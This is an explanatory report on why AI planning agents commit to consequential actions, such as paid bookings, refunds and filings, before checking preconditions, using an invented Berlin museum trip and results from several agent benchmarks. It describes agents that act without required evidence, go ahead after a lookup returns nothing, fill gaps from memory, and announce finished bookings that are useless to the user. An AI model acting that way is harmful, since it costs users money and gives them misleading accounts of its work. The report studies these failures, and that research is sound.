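# Why AI planning agents commit before checking whether conditions have changed

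## What it means to commit before checking

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. People now use agents to book travel, buy goods, cancel orders and arrange meetings. Premature commitment is the failure of taking such an action before establishing the facts it depends on, such as whether the museum is open, the flight still runs or the price still holds. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested did this in at least 37% of the episodes in which an agent attempted a single action. The failure is puzzling because the same models usually judge correctly whether an action should go ahead when a tester describes it and asks.

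### One weekend, five calls

The Pergamonmuseum in Berlin is a good example because anyone can look up whether it is open. The building closed completely for renovation in 2023, and a large part of it will reopen on June 4, 2027, according to *Pergamonmuseum reopens on June 4, 2027!*, a notice from Staatliche Museen zu Berlin, which runs the museum. Suppose that in December 2026 a user in Cologne asks an agent to book a cheap weekend in Berlin in mid-March, and adds that the point of the trip is to see the Pergamonmuseum. The run below and its prices are invented, but the calls are ordinary.

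| Step | Call | Kind of call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search trains, Cologne to Berlin and back, March 12–14, 2027 | Information-gathering | Cheapest fare €78, non-refundable |
| 2 | Search hotels near the museum, same nights | Information-gathering | Cheapest room €210, non-refundable |
| 3 | Book the room | Consequential | Confirmed |
| 4 | Buy the train tickets | Consequential | Confirmed |
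| 5 | Open the museum's visitor page | Information-gathering | Closed until June 4, 2027 |

An information-gathering call only reads data, while a consequential action changes something outside the agent, here the user's bank balance and two companies' reservation systems. The agent's trajectory is the whole recorded sequence of calls, results and messages.

Moving step 5 to the front avoids the €288 loss. The agent learns of the closure before it has anything to undo, and it can offer the user a weekend in June, a different museum, or no trip. If the user picks June 11–13, the agent makes the other four calls in their original order with the new dates. The check adds no calls, since the agent was going to open that page anyway.

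Many runs would stop at step 4. The agent reports a finished booking, and the user discovers in March that the museum is closed for refurbishment. A third version is harder to spot. *The Refurbishment of the Pergamonmuseum*, another page from Staatliche Museen zu Berlin, shows a closure notice next to a ticket link for "Pergamonmuseum. Das Panorama", a separate exhibition building nearby that remains open. An agent that searches for admission tickets before booking the hotel may buy two of these and carry on. Its trajectory then appears to include a check, although the tickets are for the wrong building.

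Chatbots have made a milder form of this mistake by recommending closed places without booking them. Travolution reported in *Test suggests 90% of results have incorrect information* that the marketing agency SEO Travel had ChatGPT write 100 two-day city itineraries, and about a quarter included a place that had closed, such as the Pergamonmuseum. This is weak evidence about current agents because nobody lost money and the test is old enough that the report still gave 2026 as the museum's reopening year. The media analyst Alan Wolk describes something closer to the Berlin run in TVREV's *If You Knew It Was Closed Why Did You Suggest I Go There?*. Wolk used four assistants on a three-week trip abroad, and they often suggested a place, sometimes one that had closed for good, and only afterwards offered to check whether it was open.

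### How an agent takes a step

The language model in an agent produces only text, so it can request a booking but can't make one itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model writes a structured request for one of them, other software carries out the request, and the result is added to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

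The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the instructions and any memory, and runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a premature booking can originate in either.

In this loop, a request to read opening hours and a request to spend €210 both consist of a tool's name and some inputs. The software runs both as they arrive unless the builders of the harness add a rule that holds payments back. The model has only its training and the text of the conversation to go on. At step 3 of the Berlin run, that text contains nothing about whether the museum is open, and no blank field shows that this information is missing.

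Evaluators have long known not to trust an agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The Berlin agent passes that test because both reservations exist, yet the trip is still worthless to the user.

### Preconditions and support

The idea of a precondition comes from classical planning, the branch of AI that uses logic to work out sequences of actions. The planning system STRIPS represented each action by the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects it produces. *Contract2Tool* (2026) adapts this scheme to the tools of language-model agents. In a planner like STRIPS, a valid plan cannot contain an action whose preconditions fail.

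Booking systems also enforce preconditions, but only their own, such as a free room and a valid card. An agent acting on someone's behalf needs a wider definition, in which a precondition is any fact that must hold for an action to achieve its purpose. Under this definition, the museum must be open for the hotel booking to serve its purpose, but the booking system doesn't check that. This is why the Berlin run produces no error message at step 3.

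Lin and colleagues give the matching definition of an action that has proper backing. Write $R(a)$ for the set of facts that must be established before action $a$. Then

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

A fact is established only once the agent has found it out, so an agent that books without checking has committed prematurely even if the museum turns out to be open. The evidence must also concern the specific thing the agent is acting on. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. Looking up a different charge, C1, does not support the refund even if the two amounts match. By the same standard, a ticket for the Panorama building does not support a trip to the main museum.

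Lin and colleagues require an agent to finish the relevant investigation before stopping, even when it should not act. An agent that declined the Berlin request without opening the museum's page would fail this standard and would have given the user no reason and no alternative.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" to mean settling early on one interpretation of a task in a way that prevents useful revision, and it studies this by comparing a model's internal states across repeated runs. An agent can settle on an interpretation without taking a consequential action, such as making a purchase. In this report, the term always refers to a consequential action.

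### Three failures that look similar

SEO Travel's itineraries also included a restaurant in Rome that does not exist, according to Travel News, in *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray*. The AI invented that restaurant, whereas a closed museum is real. The museum has an address, a website and thousands of photographs, so a search will confirm that it exists, but the agent still doesn't know when it is open. *TREK* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, tests for invention alone with 89 tasks in which the user insists on a hotel, attraction or car type that none of the required cities has. The agent should refuse and name the missing item, which it can do without checking opening dates.

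Committing before checking also differs from breaking a rule. If the user had set a limit of €250, spending €288 in Berlin would have broken a rule the agent had from the start. The actual request doesn't mention opening dates, and the agent follows every instruction it received.

Tool errors tend to be the easiest to see. An agent sends a date in the wrong format and the system rejects the call. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has separate checks for a call that the tool rejects as malformed and for a result that the agent misreads. Neither applies to the run in the table, where all five calls are valid and the agent understands each reply. (The Panorama version does involve a misreading.)

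Some existing classifications of agent errors have no category for acting too early. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents on critiques of their actions, sorts bad actions into hallucination, domain violation and wrong tool usage. Its hallucination category includes "unsupported assumptions", so a reviewer who applied it would probably put the Berlin booking in the same category as the imaginary restaurant. The two errors need different fixes, because an instruction not to make things up would not have helped in Berlin, where the agent asserted nothing about the museum.

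### When the condition changes

A condition may change after the model's training data ends but before the user asks. OpenAI lists April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its model *GPT-6 Astra*. Four days later, the Berlin museums announced the June reopening date in *The Pergamonmuseum returns* (2026). Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for the current Claude models, which is late enough to cover that announcement but not a later change, such as a burst pipe in November. A model can also miss changes that happened well before its cutoff. A travel executive quoted in Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* cites Golden Poppy, a Paris restaurant that closed in June 2024 but that ChatGPT still described as open. Writers had covered its opening heavily. A single lookup corrects this kind of error.

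A change can also fall between the check and the action. The agent reads a fare of €78, takes some seconds to compute its next request, and buys at whatever the fare is by then. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents: an agent normally assumes that its surroundings stay the same between actions. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change while the model is working out what to click. Checking again just before the purchase shortens the gap, but closes it only if the website lets the agent check and buy in a single operation.

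During a long task the interval stretches to hours, and more depends on the outdated fact, since the agent may already have made bookings based on it. For example, the rail operator may cancel the Sunday train after the agent has paid for the hotel. Sometimes the agent is told about the change. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an old version of some information, then an explicit correction when they first use it. A silent change is one that nothing in the agent's input reports, so the agent has to think to check for it. The passage of time is also silent. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents by default don't account for the time between messages. A user's "go ahead" looks the same to the agent after three hours as after three seconds, unless the harness adds a timestamp.

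The interval is longest for stored memory, the notes that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. Nobody tells the assistant that the cycling has stopped, but a request for a commuting plan now needs a different answer. Searching the notes by topic will not reveal the problem, because an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the question (*PACMI*, 2026). An assistant that had noted a few years ago that the Pergamonmuseum would reopen in 2026 would retrieve that note for the Berlin request and use it to make the booking.

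The old fare, the old timetable and the old note are all stale observations, meaning information that was true, or at least the best available, when the agent read it but may not be true when the agent uses it. The agent in the table never looked before paying, so any lookup would have saved the money. An agent with a stale observation has already looked once, and has difficulty recognising that it needs to look again.

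### Why it counts as common sense

Sensible people check whether a museum is open before paying for a trip to see it, without being told to. Michelle Jensen, a travel planner whom Ullman (2026) interviewed for *Using AI to plan your trip?*, had to arrange a two-week trip through Hawaii after storms had left some attractions open only on certain days. She looked up each attraction's website first, gave the schedules to Claude to fit together, and rechecked the result. Wolk had expected the assistants to check first too, especially because the prompt contained the word "today".

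Researchers build their tests on the same expectation. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) measures how well agents meet requirements that users expect but never state, and *VeriTrip* (2026), a travel-planning test, uses commonsense constraints to check whether an agent's plan meets such requirements without explicit instructions. People do not always agree on where the expectation applies. The museum is an easier case than whether to look up a fare again after ten minutes. Cheng and colleagues had at least five annotators judge each of 5,592 moments in conversations, asking whether the assistant should call a tool or answer from what it already had. Overall agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers set aside 46% of the samples because the annotators had reached no clear verdict.

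"Common sense" describes what people expect of the agent but does not explain why it falls short. Researchers offer four explanations. The first, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls the standard interpretation of agents' planning failures, is that language models lack a working model of the world, and so do not represent the museum as something that can close. The second is a knowing-doing gap, in which the model can state the relevant knowledge or encodes it internally but does not use it to choose the next call. The third is that developers train and score agents on finishing tasks, which rewards a completed booking more reliably than pausing to check. The fourth is that checks take time and money and most conditions usually hold, so skipping a check is sometimes reasonable.

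## How often agents act before they have checked

The most detailed measurements of premature commitment come from SafeActBench, a set of tests that Lin and colleagues released in October 2026. In simulated settings with invented records, agents issue refunds, change server settings, file compliance reports, control smart-home devices and send medical specimens to laboratories. None of the tasks involves travel. Unlike the main travel tests, which ask only for a plan, SafeActBench requires the agent to act and gives no credit for a lucky guess.

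### How SafeActBench catches an early action

In each of the 656 cases, the agent receives a request and a description of its tools, but not the list of facts that the researchers expect it to establish before acting. In 86 cases, it only has to decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to use the tools itself, and the right outcome may be no action, one action or several.

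| What the agent has to do | Cases | Success rate, worst to best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict on a proposed action | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then rightly take no action | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed sequence | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

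Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and three models from Chinese developers: GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in both the harness associated with its own family, such as Claude Code or Codex, and a shared harness built with the evaluation software Inspect. Each of the ten configurations, meaning a model plus a harness, attempted every case three times.

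The scoring depends on an "Evidence Ledger", which records each fact the agent has established, the call it came from and the entity it describes. The ledger lets the scorer catch an agent that looks up one charge and refunds another. It also tracks the results of actions, so an agent that issues a refund and then notifies the customer must quote the reference number from that refund. Stale observations don't count, and the scorer rejected all 30 trajectories in which the researchers replaced valid evidence with out-of-date evidence.

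An ordinary program, rather than a language model, compares each trajectory with the requirements of the case, so the scores aren't affected by a grader's inconsistency or wording. The scores are still only as good as the requirements. These held up well when members of the research team judged 300 of the agents' actions by hand and disagreed with the program on five, though that check was not independent.

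The standard is strict, though. A typical single-action case requires six lookups, and an agent that acts after five counts as acting too early. Some failures would seem trivial to most people. In one case, Claude read everything required and correctly left a refund alone, but failed because it answered "block" where the answer key had "defer".

### Good verdicts, early actions

The table shows a wide gap between giving a verdict and doing the task, but the two rows use different cases, and the verdict cases might be easier. Lin and colleagues therefore ran 100 of the single-action cases both ways. In the verdict version, the agent received a complete set of evidence and a proposed action, and said whether the action was permitted. In the other version, it did the original task from scratch.

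| Configuration | Correct verdict | Task carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 in Inspect | 95% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 in Inspect | 97% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode, its own harness | 99% | 33% |

Every proposed action in this comparison was valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. To rule out indiscriminate approval, the researchers added 24 proposals with a wrong detail, and all three configurations rejected all 24.

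These numbers are limited evidence. They cover two models, neither of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. The verdict version also includes the evidence, which the agent must otherwise find, so the gap reflects both failures to look and failures to act well on what the agent finds.

A follow-up experiment by Lin and colleagues separates these a little. They wrote three versions of 33 tasks, one in which the proposed action was right, one in which a detail was wrong, and one in which a decisive record was missing. The agent always had a specific proposal to assess, but sometimes it received the evidence and sometimes it had to fetch it. Having to fetch the evidence lowered the scores of Claude in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 in Codex by only about 5 percentage points each, and that of GLM in ZCode by 13. GLM in Inspect scored 10 points higher when it fetched the evidence, though it also gave 23 malformed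 answers when the evidence was supplied and only one when it wasn't.

An agent asked whether a specific proposal is permitted usually finds the correct answer. Claude in Claude Code did so 94.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% on the ordinary single-action tasks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts a correct verdict even if the agent skipped a lookup. Still, they suggest that the main problem is not an inability to search. In the ordinary tasks, the agent has to think to ask whether the action is permitted.

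The trajectories show that, in single-action episodes where the agent attempted an action, it acted before completing its checks in 37.0% (Qwen in Inspect) to 66.9% (GLM in ZCode) of cases. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did so in 38.8% and GPT-5.6 in Codex in 45.8%. When agents completed their checks before acting, they succeeded 93.2–100% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. The exception was DeepSeek in Inspect, at 83.3%. In its own harness, DeepSeek succeeded in 61.1% of cases and acted early in the other 38.9%, so all of its failures on these tasks were early actions.

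The episodes in which agents finished their checks may have been the easier ones, so making an agent finish its checks might not bring success above 93% everywhere.

Agents also stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7–62.9% of episodes where the right outcome was no action. For GLM, changing the harness mainly changed the kind of mistake it made. In the ZCode harness, it acted early in 66% of all single-action cases and took no action in 1%, compared with 29% and 37% in Inspect. Its overall failure rate was almost the same in both.

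On longer tasks, an agent can make many checks and still miss a necessary one. One task asked for four steps: submit the day's compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. Claude in Claude Code made 21 information-gathering calls and completed the first three steps. The simulator then blocked it from closing the filing because the ledger held no valid reading of the legal rule that governed it, but Claude had already submitted the report.

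### Acting without a decisive record

A trajectory can show that an agent acted without a fact, but not whether having the fact would have changed what it did. Lin and colleagues tested this by making one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases, so that the agent could no longer establish everything it needed. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen attempted the cases in their own harnesses.

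The missing record cut the share of episodes with an action by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half the episodes, when they should have acted in none. The researchers then repeated the cases with various additions, keeping the record unavailable.

| What the agent faced | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
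| Plus a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Plus a note that the task is urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Plus the relevant tool responses, laid out for the agent | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Plus the requester's word that someone had checked the record | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The warning and the note about urgency had no clear effect on any of the three models. With 43 cases per model, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed, but it would have been clear if the warning had solved the problem. Laying out the tool responses helped Qwen and may have helped the other two.

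The last row shows that, surprisingly, agents acted much less often when the requester said the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with what they can see than to missing evidence alone. Perhaps the claim works because it draws attention to the particular missing record, whereas the warning refers to missing evidence in general. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit the good results agents get when someone gives them a specific proposal to assess.

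In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied it. DeepSeek called that tool an average of 2.57 times per case when the record was unavailable, compared with 1.12 times when it was available. It still went ahead without the record in half of the cases where it was unavailable.

The logs don't establish that the agent asked for the exact record or saw the empty reply before it acted. Even if it did both, it may have recognised the gap and carried on regardless, or taken the empty reply to mean that there was nothing to worry about. Both would produce the same trajectory, so telling them apart requires methods that examine a model's internal activations. SafeActBench deliberately scores only what an observer can see.

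### What the travel tests add

In most of the travel tests, the agent searches a database and writes an itinerary but doesn't buy anything. An itinerary that includes a closed museum is therefore not yet a premature commitment, though it would become one if the agent made the bookings.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these tests. It included 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and gave agents six tools for searching about four million records. A plan passed only if it met every requirement, including unstated ones such as not visiting the same attraction twice. GPT-4 produced a passing plan 0.6% of the time, and the other models never did.

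The agents failed partly because they searched too little. For a seven-day trip, the human-made plans drew on an average of four flight searches, while the agent recorded an average of 0.8 in its notes, though it may have run others without recording them. When information was lacking, the agents invented details or left them out. Supplying all the information in advance fixed most of the omissions but raised GPT-4's pass rate only to 4.4%, so the agents of 2024 were also poor at making a plan from facts they had.

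Xie and colleagues also remarked that agents struggled to match their actions to their reasoning. In their example, the agent noted that it should keep costs down, then picked options more or less at random, including expensive ones. This early example, from a much weaker generation of models, shows a knowing-doing gap rather than a skipped check.

These scores are now out of date. *TripScore* (2025) reports that a later method combining a language model with a conventional planning algorithm passed 97% of the time on TravelPlanner. That result shows what a well-designed system can do, but it is weaker evidence about an agent planning alone. On newer and harder tests, agents working alone still fail more often than not. *TREK* (July 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trips. The best agent, using GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the trips, the median agent for 6.6%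 and the worst for none. All 15 had trouble with needs the traveller had only implied. *LifePlanner* (August 2026) found that stronger models generally do better but that scale alone does not close the gap.

A low score on a whole itinerary doesn't show which mistake caused it, so individual failures are more useful here. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes one from an agent trained on TravelPlanner tasks. The user wanted a private room where parties were allowed. The agent chose a city, searched for lodging, and found nothing there that qualified, but it did not go back and choose another city. The same agents coped well with smaller setbacks, so this failure looks like the one in the Berlin run, though without the payments. In both, the agent makes the large decision before finding the fact that should have determined it.

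#### Closed attractions and full flights

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the museum problem directly, because it included closures on purpose. The researchers built 120 trips, each in Chinese and English, from real data on transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions in popular Chinese cities. They started with a route and a date and added the traveller's wishes. Then they added obstacles that the request did not mention and that an agent could discover only by using its tools, such as a key attraction closed on the planned day or a flight with only a few seats left. Finally, they adjusted the database so that each task had exactly one best solution.

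A language model converted each finished itinerary into a standard format, and a program checked it against 21 common-sense criteria, including opening hours. GPT-5.2 did best, producing a fully correct plan in 35.0% of cases, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 22.7%. Stronger models have since replaced both. GPT-5.2's average common-sense score was 88.5%, so most of its plans were nearly right, but a single closed attraction or overlapping train can still spoil a traveller's day.

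Agents that searched more tended to score higher, and GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per trip. But Claude Opus 4.5 improved when the researchers switched on its extended reasoning, even though its calls fell slightly, from 79.5 to 72.9 per trip.

To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues went through 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5. They found three problems that matter for premature commitment:

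- The agent left out searches it needed, most often for the distance or travel time between two stops. It skipped more of them as the number of attractions grew.
- It broke constraints that nobody had stated. The researchers counted 86 errors of this type, more than one per run on average. In one example the agent tried to put four people on a flight with two tickets left.
- It failed to fit the parts together, with overlapping times or days that did not connect. This was the most common problem, with 101 errors.

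The researchers also observed that agents notice limits like seat numbers and opening hours less readily than they notice what the user has asked for. But the requests are synthetic, and the researchers warn that real users may write differently. A real traveller might well mention that the museum is the reason for the trip, as the user in the Berlin example did.

#### Falling back on memory

Agents in DeepPlanning query a tidy database, while those in *VeriTrip* search web pages, which is closer to what a deployed assistant does. They handle 228 requests using a frozen collection of 8,210 documents about 15 cities in China and the United States. The builders removed advertising but deliberately kept outdated opinions, contradictions and factual errors. The benchmark then checks each detail in the finished plan, from train numbers to opening times, against a database that the agents can't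 see.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, getting 68.6% of details right on the most complex requests. It made 37 tool calls per request, while GPT-4o made 11 and got 51.4% right. Every model searched more on complex requests than on simple ones, and was also more accurate on them. Agents seem more likely to answer from memory when a request looks easy. But Qwen3-VL-235B got only 45.6% of details right despite making 29 calls per complex request, apparently because it found the right documents but copied facts from them badly.

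Agents were instructed to search again after an unsuccessful search, but they tended to supply the missing details from memory instead, and those details were often wrong. Similarly, some agents in SafeActBench acted even though they could not find a record, but they did repeat the search first.

In the standard version of the test, the user supplies a photograph of an attraction and the agent has to identify it. When the researchers gave the name instead, GPT-4o's plans became slightly less accurate, with 52.6% of details correct instead of 56.1%. Qwen-VL-Max also lost a few points, while GPT-4o-mini barely changed. The researchers attribute the drop to models relying on memory when they recognize a name, whereas an unfamiliar picture forces them to look things up. Small differences across three older models are weak evidence for that. If they are right, an agent is especially likely to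 skip the check for a place as well known as the Pergamonmuseum.

*VeriTrip* warns that its results do not extend to live booking, where prices change and tickets sell out. Like VeriTrip, TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning use fixed databases, so none of the three can show what an agent does when a fact changes between the check and the booking.

#### Five skills, tested one at a time

An agent may include a closed museum in a plan because it didn't treat opening days as a constraint, or because it did but searched badly. The finished itinerary alone doesn't show which. To separate such failures, Bo-Wen Zhang, Jin Ye and colleagues split travel planning into five skills in May 2026: extracting the constraints from a request, using tools, generating a plan, identifying errors and correcting them. For each skill, they supplied the correct results of the earlier stages so that earlier mistakes couldn't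 affect the result. *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, including Zhang and Ye, had already described constraints as a persistent bottleneck.

*LLMs Fail at Implicit Travel Constraints, New Benchmark Shows*, a machine-written news item from gentic.news, reports that the models were good at extracting constraints the user had stated but poor at inferring unstated ones. For instance, a model would pick up a ban on flights after 10 p.m. but miss that a layover should be of reasonable length. The models also corrected themselves badly, overreacting to small errors and holding on to wrong choices. The item gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much worse the models did on unstated constraints.

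If the finding holds up, part of the problem starts very early, when the agent lists its constraints. An agent that never lists "the museum must be open" has no reason to search for the opening dates, however good it is at searching. This agrees with *TREK* and DeepPlanning, which both found unstated needs or limits especially difficult. The high verdict scores in SafeActBench fit this less well, but in that benchmark the proposed action and the supplied evidence already indicate what is relevant.

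### Never looked up, or looked up and ignored

"Failing to check" covers two different events. In the Berlin run, the agent paid without first opening the museum's page. Another agent might open the page, receive the closure notice and book anyway. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often each happens. They call a failure "incomplete" if the agent never obtained the information its action required, and "overlooked" if the action contradicted information already in the conversation.

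The sample consisted of 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs, chosen at random, from each of two tests, AppWorld and ALFWorld. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

| Test | Never obtained | Obtained but overlooked | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

In one AppWorld task, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all apps. The agent deleted it from one and assumed, without checking, that no other app stored it. In other runs, the agent found the right note or document but did not read it, and wrote code for a format it had guessed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents treat looking things up as optional when they are already confident about what they will find. They think the information agents overlook is often many steps back in the conversation,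 or deep inside a long reply full of irrelevant fields.

The counts are rough. With 30 runs, the true share of "never obtained" failures in AppWorld could be anywhere between about 22% and 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld runs and chose one main cause for each, though the main cause can be unclear. A simple text-matching script labelled the ALFWorld runs. It can detect that a fact appeared earlier, but it is less reliable at showing that overlooking the fact caused the failure. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out cases where an agent assumed something and happened to be right, which SafeActBench does catch.

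Even so, the distinction affects how to interpret some of the other results. Zhang and colleagues put the case of the flight with two tickets left among errors that agents make despite having the correct information, rather than among skipped checks. DeepPlanning's flight tool may well have shown the agent how many seats remained. The SafeActBench agents that queried a tool for a missing record and then acted may also have had the correct information. More lookups would probably not have helped in these cases, though they would have helped the agent with the payment card.

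SafeActBench and *ACCORD* seem to disagree about how often agents overlook information. In SafeActBench, agents that had gathered all the evidence rarely went wrong on a single action. One exception was GPT-5.6 in Codex, which read the correct identifier for a bibliography and then submitted a different one. In AppWorld, overlooked information accounts for a third of the sampled failures. Some of the difference comes from the measures, since SafeActBench's is a failure rate among well-prepared actions and AppWorld's is a share of failures. The models probably matter too. The AppWorld count used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and nobody has yet repeated the count with either.

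## What agents do when conditions change after the check

Outside the fixed databases of the travel tests, an agent can check everything it should and still act on facts that have since changed. How well it copes depends partly on how it learns of the change. A broken tool returns an error message and an airline may send a cancellation notice, but a museum that changes its closing day may only update its website, where the agent will see the change only if it looks again.

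### A tool stops working

When a tool fails openly, the agent receives an error message instead of a result. It can then try again, find another way or give up.

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents find another solution when their first one fails. They generated 830 questions about databases and 4,450 small functions for answering them. Each question had at least two solutions that shared no functions, such as one function that returned the answer directly and a pair that produced it in two steps. The agent had to search for suitable functions. When it tried its first solution, the software reported that the function was unavailable and suggested trying a different one.

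Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without the failure and 41.1% with it, while GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. Accuracy fell by a similar proportion in three open models. The agents seem to have mainly struggled to find a substitute, since the right function never appeared in their search results in 53–66% of the failed runs. When the researchers removed the search and gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, the failure reduced its accuracy only slightly.

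Those models are old, but newer agents also respond poorly to a lasting fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which tests tools connected through a common standard called MCP, found that agents treat failures as temporary. They retry with small variations and don't work out whether the fault will last. Some answer from memory instead. One agent wrote a detailed comparison of two programming interfaces without successfully calling the tool it was supposed to use. Memory may be good enough for general knowledge, but an agent that fills in the Pergamonmuseum's opening dates from memory because it can't load the museum's website has not checked them.

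### A cancellation arrives after the plan is made

Suppose the agent has planned the Berlin weekend, the user has accepted the plan, and the rail operator then cancels the Sunday train. The agent receives a notice, so it doesn't have to detect the change itself, but it must decide how much of the trip to reconsider.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways of handling changed conditions. They took complete itineraries from the *TREK* travel test and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable, removing one item in 500 cases and two or three at once in another 200. In 125 of the 500 single-item cases, no valid trip remained because the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that the trip was impossible.

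Full replanning treats the disrupted trip as a new one. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting a list of conditions, builds a new itinerary. Hierarchical repair arranges the existing trip as a tree of tasks and subtasks, finds the step that no longer works, and replaces the part of the tree around it. It replaces a larger part only if that fails. It uses no language model. In direct editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items in the itinerary.

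The table shows the best-scoring language model for each method. "Kept" is the average share of the original itinerary that survived when the method found a valid new one.

| Method | One disruption: success | Kept | Several disruptions: success | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65.4% | 93.0% | 57.3% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 92.7% | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| Direct editing | 88.6% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.7% |

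Repair keeps more because it starts from the existing trip. Write $P$ for the accepted itinerary, $F$ for the set of itineraries that are still possible and meet the traveller's requirements, and $d(P,X)$ for the number of changes needed to turn $P$ into $X$. The ideal revision is then

$$P^* \in \arg\min_{X \in F} d(P,X).$$

The full replanner in this study searches for any member of $F$ and ignores $d$, so it may replace a hotel the traveller has already chosen with another that also meets the requirements. Hierarchical repair and direct editing don't guarantee the fewest changes either, but they leave most of $P$ alone. After a single disruption, they made about one change on average, compared with 6.6 for full replanning.

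In the 346 single-disruption cases that both hierarchical repair and full replanning with Gemini solved, repair kept 92.7% of the itinerary and replanning kept 64.7%, so the gap isn't a result of repair succeeding only on easier trips.

For the Berlin trip, a repair would look for another Sunday train. A full replan might return a valid weekend with a different hotel, and an agent that carried it out would waste the €210 room. Yuan and colleagues counted changes to accepted plans, not money lost on paid bookings, so the study doesn't show how often replanning would waste money. Repair could also be slow, and it hit the five-minute time limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

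The high success rates are weak evidence about what a language model would do alone, because conventional software did most of the planning in the two best methods. Direct editing relied more on the model, and its results varied more. It recognised every impossible trip with Gemini or DeepSeek, but only 48% with Qwen 3.8 Flash. All three methods also received the disruption as part of their input, so none had to detect it.

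### A change slips in before the purchase

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two uncoordinated events happens first. For example, an agent might read that a hotel has one room left and try to book it. The agent gets the room unless another guest books first, in which case the agent is acting on a stale observation.

In this example, the hotel's system would probably reject the second booking with an ordinary error message. It would not return an error if the museum had since announced a closure for that weekend.

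*Mind the Gap* introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a test for this interval between check and use. It has 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each of which needs at least two tool calls. The researchers reviewed the reference solutions by hand and judged that 56 of the tasks could contain a gap, because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. For instance, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar, and a colleague could take it before the agent creates a meeting there.

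They tried three measures on an agent using GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of plans containing a gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of calls caught 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions, and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Merging the two calls into one tool removed the pause in which the model reads the first result and writes the next request.

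With all three measures in place, the share of executed trajectories containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. If each task ran once, the number of trajectories with a gap fell from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 plans the researchers had judged risky. The test counts opportunities for error, so it doesn't show how often a condition would change during the gap.

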